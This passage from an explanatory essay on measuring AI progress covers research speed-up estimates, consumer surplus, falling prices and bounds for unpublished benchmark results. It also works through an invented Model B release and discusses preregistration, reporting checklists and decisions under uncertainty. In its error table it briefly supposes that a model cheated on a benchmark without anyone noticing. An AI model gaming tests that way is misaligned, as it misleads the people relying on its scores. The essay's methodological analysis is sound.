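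2. Better software requires both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing doesn't speed up, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the old level.

Cotra notes that this fits the staff's own figure of 12. The agreement is not strong confirmation, because the result depends heavily on the assumptions. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, doubling the pace of research would take only 3.5 times as much labour. Both calculations also assume that AI caused essentially all of the speed-up, whereas METR guessed about 80%.

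Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company considers itself close to the threshold in its safety policy for AI dramatically accelerating progress. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. The amount of code and the staff polls could not settle the disagreement, because the threshold concerns how fast progress is and what is causing it.

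### Free services and falling prices

Official statistics can make AI's benefits look smaller than they are. GDP measures consumption mainly by what people pay, so a free chatbot adds little to it directly, however useful it is. If someone used to pay $200 for a translation and now gets an equally good one free, recorded spending on translation falls by $200. The person is better off, but total consumption also falls unless they spend the money on something else.

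Quality gains cause a similar problem. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month for two years, and the second year's model does three times as much useful work. Spending is the same in both years. Real GDP, which adjusts for price changes, will include the improvement only if statisticians count it as a fall in price, which is difficult for a product that changes every few months.

When prices fall, revenue alone understates growth in the amount of AI work customers can buy. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a company that spent the same amount as the year before could buy about 13 times as much work of the same standard, while its supplier's revenue stayed flat. If the company quadrupled its spending, it could buy about 52 times as much, while the supplier's revenue from it rose only fourfold.

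The price of some tasks has fallen even faster. In Epoch's example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at a steady rate of 13-fold a year. Quoting only this example would exaggerate the general trend.

Faults in a benchmark also distort the cost trends based on it. If a small, cheap model has seen the questions in training, it can reach the chosen score without matching the older model's ability, and the fall in cost will look too large. A 13-fold fall shows that an existing level of performance has become much cheaper. It does not show that models are 13 times as capable, or whether the most expensive model has improved.

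### Consumer surplus

Economists have a measure for benefits that people don't pay for. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it:

consumer surplus = value to users − price paid

Someone who values a month of chatbot use at $50 and pays $20 gets a surplus of $30, or $50 if the chatbot is free.

Researchers can estimate the value of a free product by asking people whether they would keep it or give it up for a month in return for a payment, then varying the payment to find how much people would need. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used this method in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025) to estimate that generative AI gave Americans a surplus of $97 billion in 2024. An average of $100 a month for 80 million users would give about the same total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*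 put the value to US consumers at $172 billion a year by early 2026 and found that the median value per user had tripled in a year.

Survey estimates of this kind are rough. People often demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, which raises the estimate. If respondents don't actually have to give up the product, they can name any amount without consequence. They may also have little idea how they would manage without AI for a month.

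A few enthusiasts can dominate the average. If three users would have to be paid $10, $40 and $250 to give up a free chatbot, their total surplus is $300 and the average is $100, but the median is $40. One extra enthusiast included in the sample by chance can raise the national estimate by billions of dollars.

The estimates can also understate AI's total benefit. A survey about people's own use may miss gains to their employers, or to patients whose doctors use AI. It can just as easily miss harms to other people. For example, a student might need to be paid $100 to give up a chatbot while classmates are using one, but still prefer that nobody had it.

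Even an accurate estimate of consumer surplus would not measure capability, because surplus also depends on price, the number of users and the available alternatives. Making a $20-a-month service free adds $20 a month to each subscriber's surplus without changing the model. Doubling the number of users can double total surplus. If two companies offer equally good free chatbots, people would lose almost nothing if one disappeared, however capable both are.

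Surplus also gives the most weight to what many people want. A model that helps 100 million people write emails may produce a very large surplus using abilities that are years old, while one that can prove a famous conjecture may add almost nothing. A yearly rise in surplus may be partly due to better models, but it may also be due to lower prices, new users and people finding more uses for models they already had.

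## Reporting progress with both kinds of error in view

An analyst who wants to say how good a new model is has to deal with errors in both directions, and can rarely measure all of them. Correcting only the errors that inflate scores makes AI look weaker than it is, and correcting only the others makes it look stronger. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. State the exact claim: which version of the model, in which scaffold, with how much computing and how many attempts, on what kind of task and at what date.
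2. List the errors that could make the published figure too high and those that could make it too low.
3. Estimate the size of each error, preferably from tests of this model and otherwise from similar cases.
4. Mark the remaining errors as unknown, which is not the same as zero.
5. Report one range for the level and another for the trend, with the assumptions behind each.

The first step matters most, because a test condition that distorts one claim may be harmless for another. A result obtained with a powerful scaffold overstates what the model can do alone, but not what a product that includes the scaffold can do. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), also begins by asking evaluators to state the purpose of a test and the uses it should inform.

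### Bounds for missing results

Suppose that a developer runs ten tests, each scored from 0% to 100%, and publishes four of them with a mean of 80%. If the model scored 0% on the other six, the mean of all ten is

(4 × 80% + 6 × 0%) / 10 = 32%

If it scored 100% on the other six, the mean is

(4 × 80% + 6 × 100%) / 10 = 92%

So the true mean lies between 32% and 92%, whatever the developer's reasons for publishing those four. Economists call this partial identification, because the data narrow the answer to a range but not to a single number. Manski (2026), who developed much of the theory, explains it in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. For a published mean p and a missing share m, the bounds are

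(1 − m)p ≤ true mean ≤ (1 − m)p + m

The range is as wide as the missing share, here 60 points. Adding more questions to the four published tests wouldn't narrow it. As *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains, this kind of uncertainty shrinks only with better data, such as data with fewer gaps.

The formula also needs the total number of tests, which companies seldom give. Some evidence suggests that unpublished results are common. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five safety benchmark developers for *Between Rigor and Reality*, and those working in industry said they relied on internal evaluations, such as attempts to provoke bad behaviour and reviews of user logs, instead of published benchmarks.

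An analyst can narrow the range by assuming something about the missing results:

| Assumption about the six unpublished results | Mean of all ten |
|---|---|
| None | 32% to 92% |
| They average no more than the published four | 32% to 80% |
| They also average at least 50%, the previous model's mean on those tests | 62% to 80% |
| They average exactly the same as the published four | 80% |

Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. A reader who sees only "62% to 80%" can't tell that the range depends on two assumptions, so the analyst has to state them. Both could be wrong, since the developer may have left out a test of dangerous skills because the model did too well on it, and new models sometimes do worse than old ones. People make the assumption in the last row, usually without saying so, when they treat the published average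 as the average of all the tests.

Testing was selective at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when health services mostly tested people who had symptoms or had been near an infected person. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2020) bounds the share of people in Illinois infected by 24 April 2020 between 0.4% and 52.5%. The bounds depend on assumptions about the accuracy of the tests and on the assumption that untested people were infected at a lower rate than tested people. This range is very wide, but the official case counts gave a false impression of precision.

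Several sources can give a narrower range together than any of them does alone. In an example from Manski, data from three doctors put patients' chance of survival at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. If the true chance is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. The narrowest range, 40% to 70%, doesn't affect this result. An analyst could combine several testers' ranges for an AI model this way, but only if they tested the same version in comparable conditions.

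Bounds on a trend can be even wider. Suppose that last year's model averaged 70% on the same four tests, and that the developer published nothing about the other six in either year. The change in the overall mean could then be anything from a fall of 56 points to a rise of 64. If the new model did no worse on average on the other six, the overall gain is at least 4 points. If the four published tests are also the ones with the largest gains, the overall gain is at most 10 points. It is especially important to state these two plausible assumptions because together they narrow the range from 120 points to 6.

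### One invented release from start to finish

A company announces that its new Model B scores 80% on a public test of 500 coding tasks, 25 points more than Model A scored a year earlier in an older scaffold. The company tried ten private versions of Model B on the test and released the one with the highest score. It ran the test in a strong scaffold that it also sells to customers.

An outside tester then writes 400 new tasks, keeps them private and runs both models in a simpler standard scaffold. Model A finished training before anyone had published either set of tasks.

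| | 500 public tasks | 400 fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, standard scaffold | 52% | 52% |
| Model B, standard scaffold | 72% | 64% |
| Model B, company's scaffold | 80% | Not tested |

The analyst decides to estimate how often the released Model B solves fresh tasks of this kind, using the scaffold that customers get and one submission per task. The table does not include this figure.

The next step is to list the possible errors in the published 80%, as a measure of that ability:

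| Possible error | Effect on the score | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| Model B had seen some tasks | Raises it | About 8 points, including some luck from choosing a version |
| The company picked the best of ten versions | Raises it | 1 to 3 points, probably part of the 8 |
| The company used a strong scaffold | None for this claim | 0 |
| Model B cheated without anyone noticing | Raises it | Unknown |
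| Some tasks reject correct solutions | Lowers it | Unknown |
| The computing budget was too small | Lowers it | Unknown |

The 8 points are the gap between Model B's scores on public and fresh tasks. Model A did equally well on both, which suggests that the two sets are about equally hard. But all four scores have random errors, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about 17 points. The estimate for picking the best of ten versions comes from the best-of-N formula and depends on how similar their errors were.

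The analyst would do better to start from the 64% on fresh tasks than to subtract any of this from 80%, because Model B hadn't seen those tasks and the company hadn't used them to choose a version. How much the company's scaffold would add is still unknown.

Without assumptions, the missing score could be from 0% to 100%. If the stronger scaffold doesn't lower the score on fresh tasks, the missing score is at least 64%. On the public tasks, the scaffold turned 8 of every 28 failures, or 29%, into successes. If it does so for no larger a share of failures on fresh tasks, it adds at most 10 points, so the missing score is between 64% and 74%. Random error in the 64% widens that range to 59% to 78%. Running the fresh tasks in the company's scaffold would measure the missing score without either assumption.

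The cleanest way to measure the trend is to test both models on fresh tasks with the same scaffold. On that comparison, Model B gained 12 points in a year (95% confidence interval about 5 to 19), roughly half the advertised 25. This estimate could still be too low if the standard scaffold limits Model B more than it limited Model A.

Three months later, a news outlet reports that the company's staff are using an unreleased Model C, which scored 88% on the public test. This matters to anyone who wants to know what the best existing AI can do, though it changes nothing about Model B. If Model C is at least as good as Model B, the lower end of Model B's range is still a lower limit for the best existing AI, but there is no useful upper limit. Nobody outside the company can test how many of the public tasks Model C had seen. If the company is also waiting longer than before to release its models,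 the public trend understates how fast its technology is improving.

The analyst's report could then read:

- **Level:** Model B probably solves between 59% and 78% of fresh tasks in the scaffold that customers get. This assumes that the scaffold does no harm and rescues no larger a share of failures than it did on the public tasks.
- **Trend:** In the standard scaffold, Model B solves about 12 points more than Model A did a year ago, with a range of 5 to 19.
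- **Unknown:** Nobody has checked the fresh tasks for faults, looked for cheating or tried a larger computing budget. A stronger unreleased model probably exists.

### Errors that overlap and errors that seem to cancel

Errors can overlap, so subtracting each one separately can count the same points twice. Subtracting 8 points for seen tasks, 3 for picking the best version and 8 for the strong scaffold would leave Model B with 61%, which is lower than the 64% it scored on fresh tasks in the weaker scaffold. The total is too low because some of the 8-point gap between public and fresh tasks comes from picking the luckiest version, not from memory.

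The scaffold's effect can also depend on contamination. If the company's scaffold lets Model B search old project files, and this helps it reproduce fixes from its training data, most of the scaffold's 8-point gain would disappear on fresh tasks. If the scaffold instead helps Model B test its own code, the gain should carry over.

Overlap also affects how random errors add up. Two independent errors of 5 points each combine to about 7 points, because they rarely reach their extremes together. If they have the same cause, they can add up to 10 points.

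Errors in opposite directions may not cancel. If contamination inflates a score by 2 to 12 points and a weak scaffold lowers it by 0 to 10, the net error is anywhere from 8 points too low to 12 points too high. The midpoint is close to zero, but the range is twice as wide as for either error alone. In Manski's COVID-19 example, both errors made the reported infection rate too low, because health services left infected people untested and the swabs missed many infections among the people they did test.

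Two errors can even offset each other in the level and reinforce each other in the trend:

| | Inflation from seen tasks | Loss from a weak scaffold | Net error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | +2 | −8 | −6 |
| Year 2 | +8 | −2 | +6 |

The net error averages zero over the two years. But growing contamination and improving scaffolds both inflate the apparent gain, by a total of 12 points.

### Comparing the remedies

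| Remedy | Error it reduces most | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering tests in advance | Choosing tests, settings or scoring rules after seeing results | Careful planning, and being stuck with poor choices | Trial runs that nobody mentions |
| Publishing every run | Selective publication and best-of-N | Exposing failures, business plans and sometimes test questions | Tests that nobody ran |
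| Independent reruns | Flattering settings and plain mistakes | Computing, staff and access to the model | Contamination, which inflates the rerun too |
| Private fresh questions | Contamination | Paying experts again for each new set | Weak elicitation, and faults that outsiders can't see |
| Audit trails | Faulty tasks and hidden requirements | Expert review, and a risk of leaking answers | Abilities that the benchmark doesn't cover |
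| Outside access to internal models | Understatement from unreleased models, and claims nobody can check | Security risks and exposure of trade secrets | Anything the company withholds or redacts |

Most of these remedies mainly reduce overstatement. Outside access is the main exception, though audits and reruns can also uncover faults or settings that made a score too low. An analyst who pushes only for fresh questions and advance registration will therefore tend to lower estimates of AI's abilities without learning much about abilities the tests missed.

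Preregistration means publicly committing to the methods and analysis before collecting any data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues for it in experiments on how AI agents behave. To show how much freedom researchers have, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether models' estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, as people's do. Depending on the version, the models seemed to have a strong human-like bias, no bias or the opposite bias. Capability benchmarks leave less freedom because their questions and scoring rules are usually fixed, but developers still choose scaffolds, budgets and which benchmarks to report.

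Other researchers object that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make the problem worse, because researchers can try many versions and report one. It is harder to prevent someone from running the tests first and registering the winning version afterwards. Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose their trial runs, which helps only if they are honest.

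*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids that problem by registering a plan for models that don't exist yet. On 25 March 2026 the researchers fixed their data, settings, scoring rules and criteria for which future models to include. They later ran the plan on six models released after that date, which nobody could have tried out beforehand. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), which tests existing models, locked its plan with a digital fingerprint that exposes later edits. If the researchers find a flaw after running the tests, they leave the original file unchanged. This prevents convenient corrections, but it also keeps a bad criterion on the record.

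Registration is still rare in AI testing, and so are results that others can rerun exactly. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100,000 reported results for *Evaluation Cards*. They found:

- No benchmark in the collection had a link to a registered plan, though the sources may not have recorded such links.
- 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun, most often the limit on output length. EvalEval's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, the project's live site, gives 78% for a larger collection.
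- Only one party had reported 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark.
- Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases.

Chance must explain some of those differences, because the 5% threshold ignores random error. But the method of combining ranges requires that two testers measured the same thing, and the differences are a good reason not to assume they did. Developers could also easily supply the missing settings, since they already know them. On 180 pairings that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers gave none of the basic settings, and outsiders gave 16.6% of them on average.

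Outside access to internal models costs much more, but testing public models cannot replace it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. Outside testers such as METR rely on AI companies for access and computing. A tester with public funding and a legal right of access would depend less on the companies' goodwill.

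### STREAM and audit trails

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, then proposed a reporting checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, short for "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological skills that someone could misuse. The checklist items include how many questions a test has, how graders scored the answers, which version of the model took the test, how testers elicited its abilities, how well human experts did and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. If publishing a detail would help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

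Three of STREAM's creators then applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any. None of the reports gave an example question, fully described its elicitation or stated what concrete results would have proved its conclusions wrong.

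The documentation for any single test was usually much thinner than those totals suggest. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 relevant criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The Gemini report's highest count for any test was 5 of 19.

Some of the omissions hid real ability. OpenAI's report showed o3 and the older o1 tied at 59% on a virology test in which models pick one correct answer. When the test's creators later used their recommended format, in which models must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably saturated. The Gemini report left out human scores, so readers couldn't see that the model beat experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the rest. (For one of the tests, the human score comes from a harder format, so that comparison is rough.)

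Three reports from one spring can't show how the whole industry behaves, and all three appeared before STREAM did. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed. TAIRC's *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like* notes that developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Both could be true, because the index also covers training data, computing and how people use the models.

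STREAM rates only how a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a badly designed benchmark. The checklist also doesn't include the number of tests the developer ran but left out. Adding that number would let readers calculate bounds like those for the ten tests.

To address benchmark quality, Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would show how reviewers checked the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require and what the benchmark's creators did to limit leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would include a separate score for that part.

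Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but didn't describe the tasks or how anyone had checked them. An analyst can't tell whether the 4.6-point gain reflects better programming, a few faulty tasks or chance. The company could keep the test private but let an independent reviewer see the tasks, then publish the reviewer's findings.

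### Deciding with a wide range

People have long objected that ranges like these are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran helped propose worst-case calculations for incomplete surveys in 1954, but by 1977 he too thought the ranges they produced were too wide.

Some worst-case ranges are still usable. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests how well language models predict people's answers when they have different information about each person. Models sometimes gave no valid answer, so the researchers let the error for each missing answer range from the best possible value to the worst. The results still showed which condition did better in 256 of 270 comparisons. That number fell to 102 when the researchers also allowed for chance in who took part, so in many of these comparisons the sample of people was a bigger problem than the missing answers.

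A wide range can settle a decision if every value in it leads to the same choice. Model B's range is 59% to 78%, so a company that needs a coding agent to succeed 90% of the time shouldn't rely on it, but a company that would be happy with 50% can. Suppose, though, that a safety rule requires extra protections for any model that could score 75%. Someone who saw only the midpoint of about 68% would wrongly conclude that Model B doesn't need them, because 75% is within its range.

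When a range includes both good and bad outcomes, Manski recommends a rule called minimax regret. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available one would have been, and the rule picks the choice with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose that contractors fix 70% of a company's bugs, at the same cost as Model B:

| Choice | Worst case | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Use only Model B | It fixes 59% | 11 |
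| Use only contractors | Model B would have fixed 78% | 8 |

If the company has to choose one, the rule selects the contractors. If it can split the work, the rule assigns 8 / (8 + 11), or 42%, to Model B, and the worst-case regret falls to about 4.6 points. Splitting also gives the company data on Model B's performance, which it can use to adjust the shares later.

Under this rule, only the ends of the range affect the decision, however unlikely they are, and the rule works only if the analyst has included every serious possibility. Someone with good grounds for assigning probabilities may do better by maximising the expected result. The table also treats every unfixed bug as equally harmful, although a wrong fix that looks right may be much worse than no fix. But reporting only "64%" or "80%" would solve none of these problems, and it would hide how much the decision depends on guesswork.

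### Weak evidence in a two-sided list

Listing errors in both directions can create a false balance. A table with three reasons to lower an estimate and three to raise it looks even-handed, even if the first three come from experiments and the others are speculation. Companies could exploit this by answering every measured weakness with speculation about hidden strengths, and sceptics could dismiss good results by speculating about contamination.

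The list needs two further columns to prevent this, one for the estimated size of each error and one for the evidence behind it. Three kinds of evidence call for different treatment:

- A measurement on this model, such as Model B's scores on fresh tasks, can move the range directly.
- A measurement on similar models can widen the range, if the analyst explains why the comparison is fair.
- A mere possibility goes in the notes as unknown and doesn't move the range, until someone finds evidence that it affects this model.

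A fair range therefore need not be centred on the reported figure, or even include it. In the COVID-19 case, both known errors made the reported infection rate too low, so a symmetrical range around it would have been wrong. Similarly, the published 80% for Model B lies above the whole range of 59% to 78%, because the best evidence, a direct test on fresh tasks, suggests a lower score.

A range that leaves out unmeasured errors may leave out the largest one. For Model B, nobody knows how many of the fresh tasks reject correct solutions. If 15% do and Model B can't pass them, its score of 64% on all the tasks corresponds to 75% on the rest. An analyst shouldn't include that error in the range without evidence, but can say how much it would matter and recommend checking a sample of the tasks. That check would probably be a better use of the next week of expert time than measuring the contamination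 more precisely.
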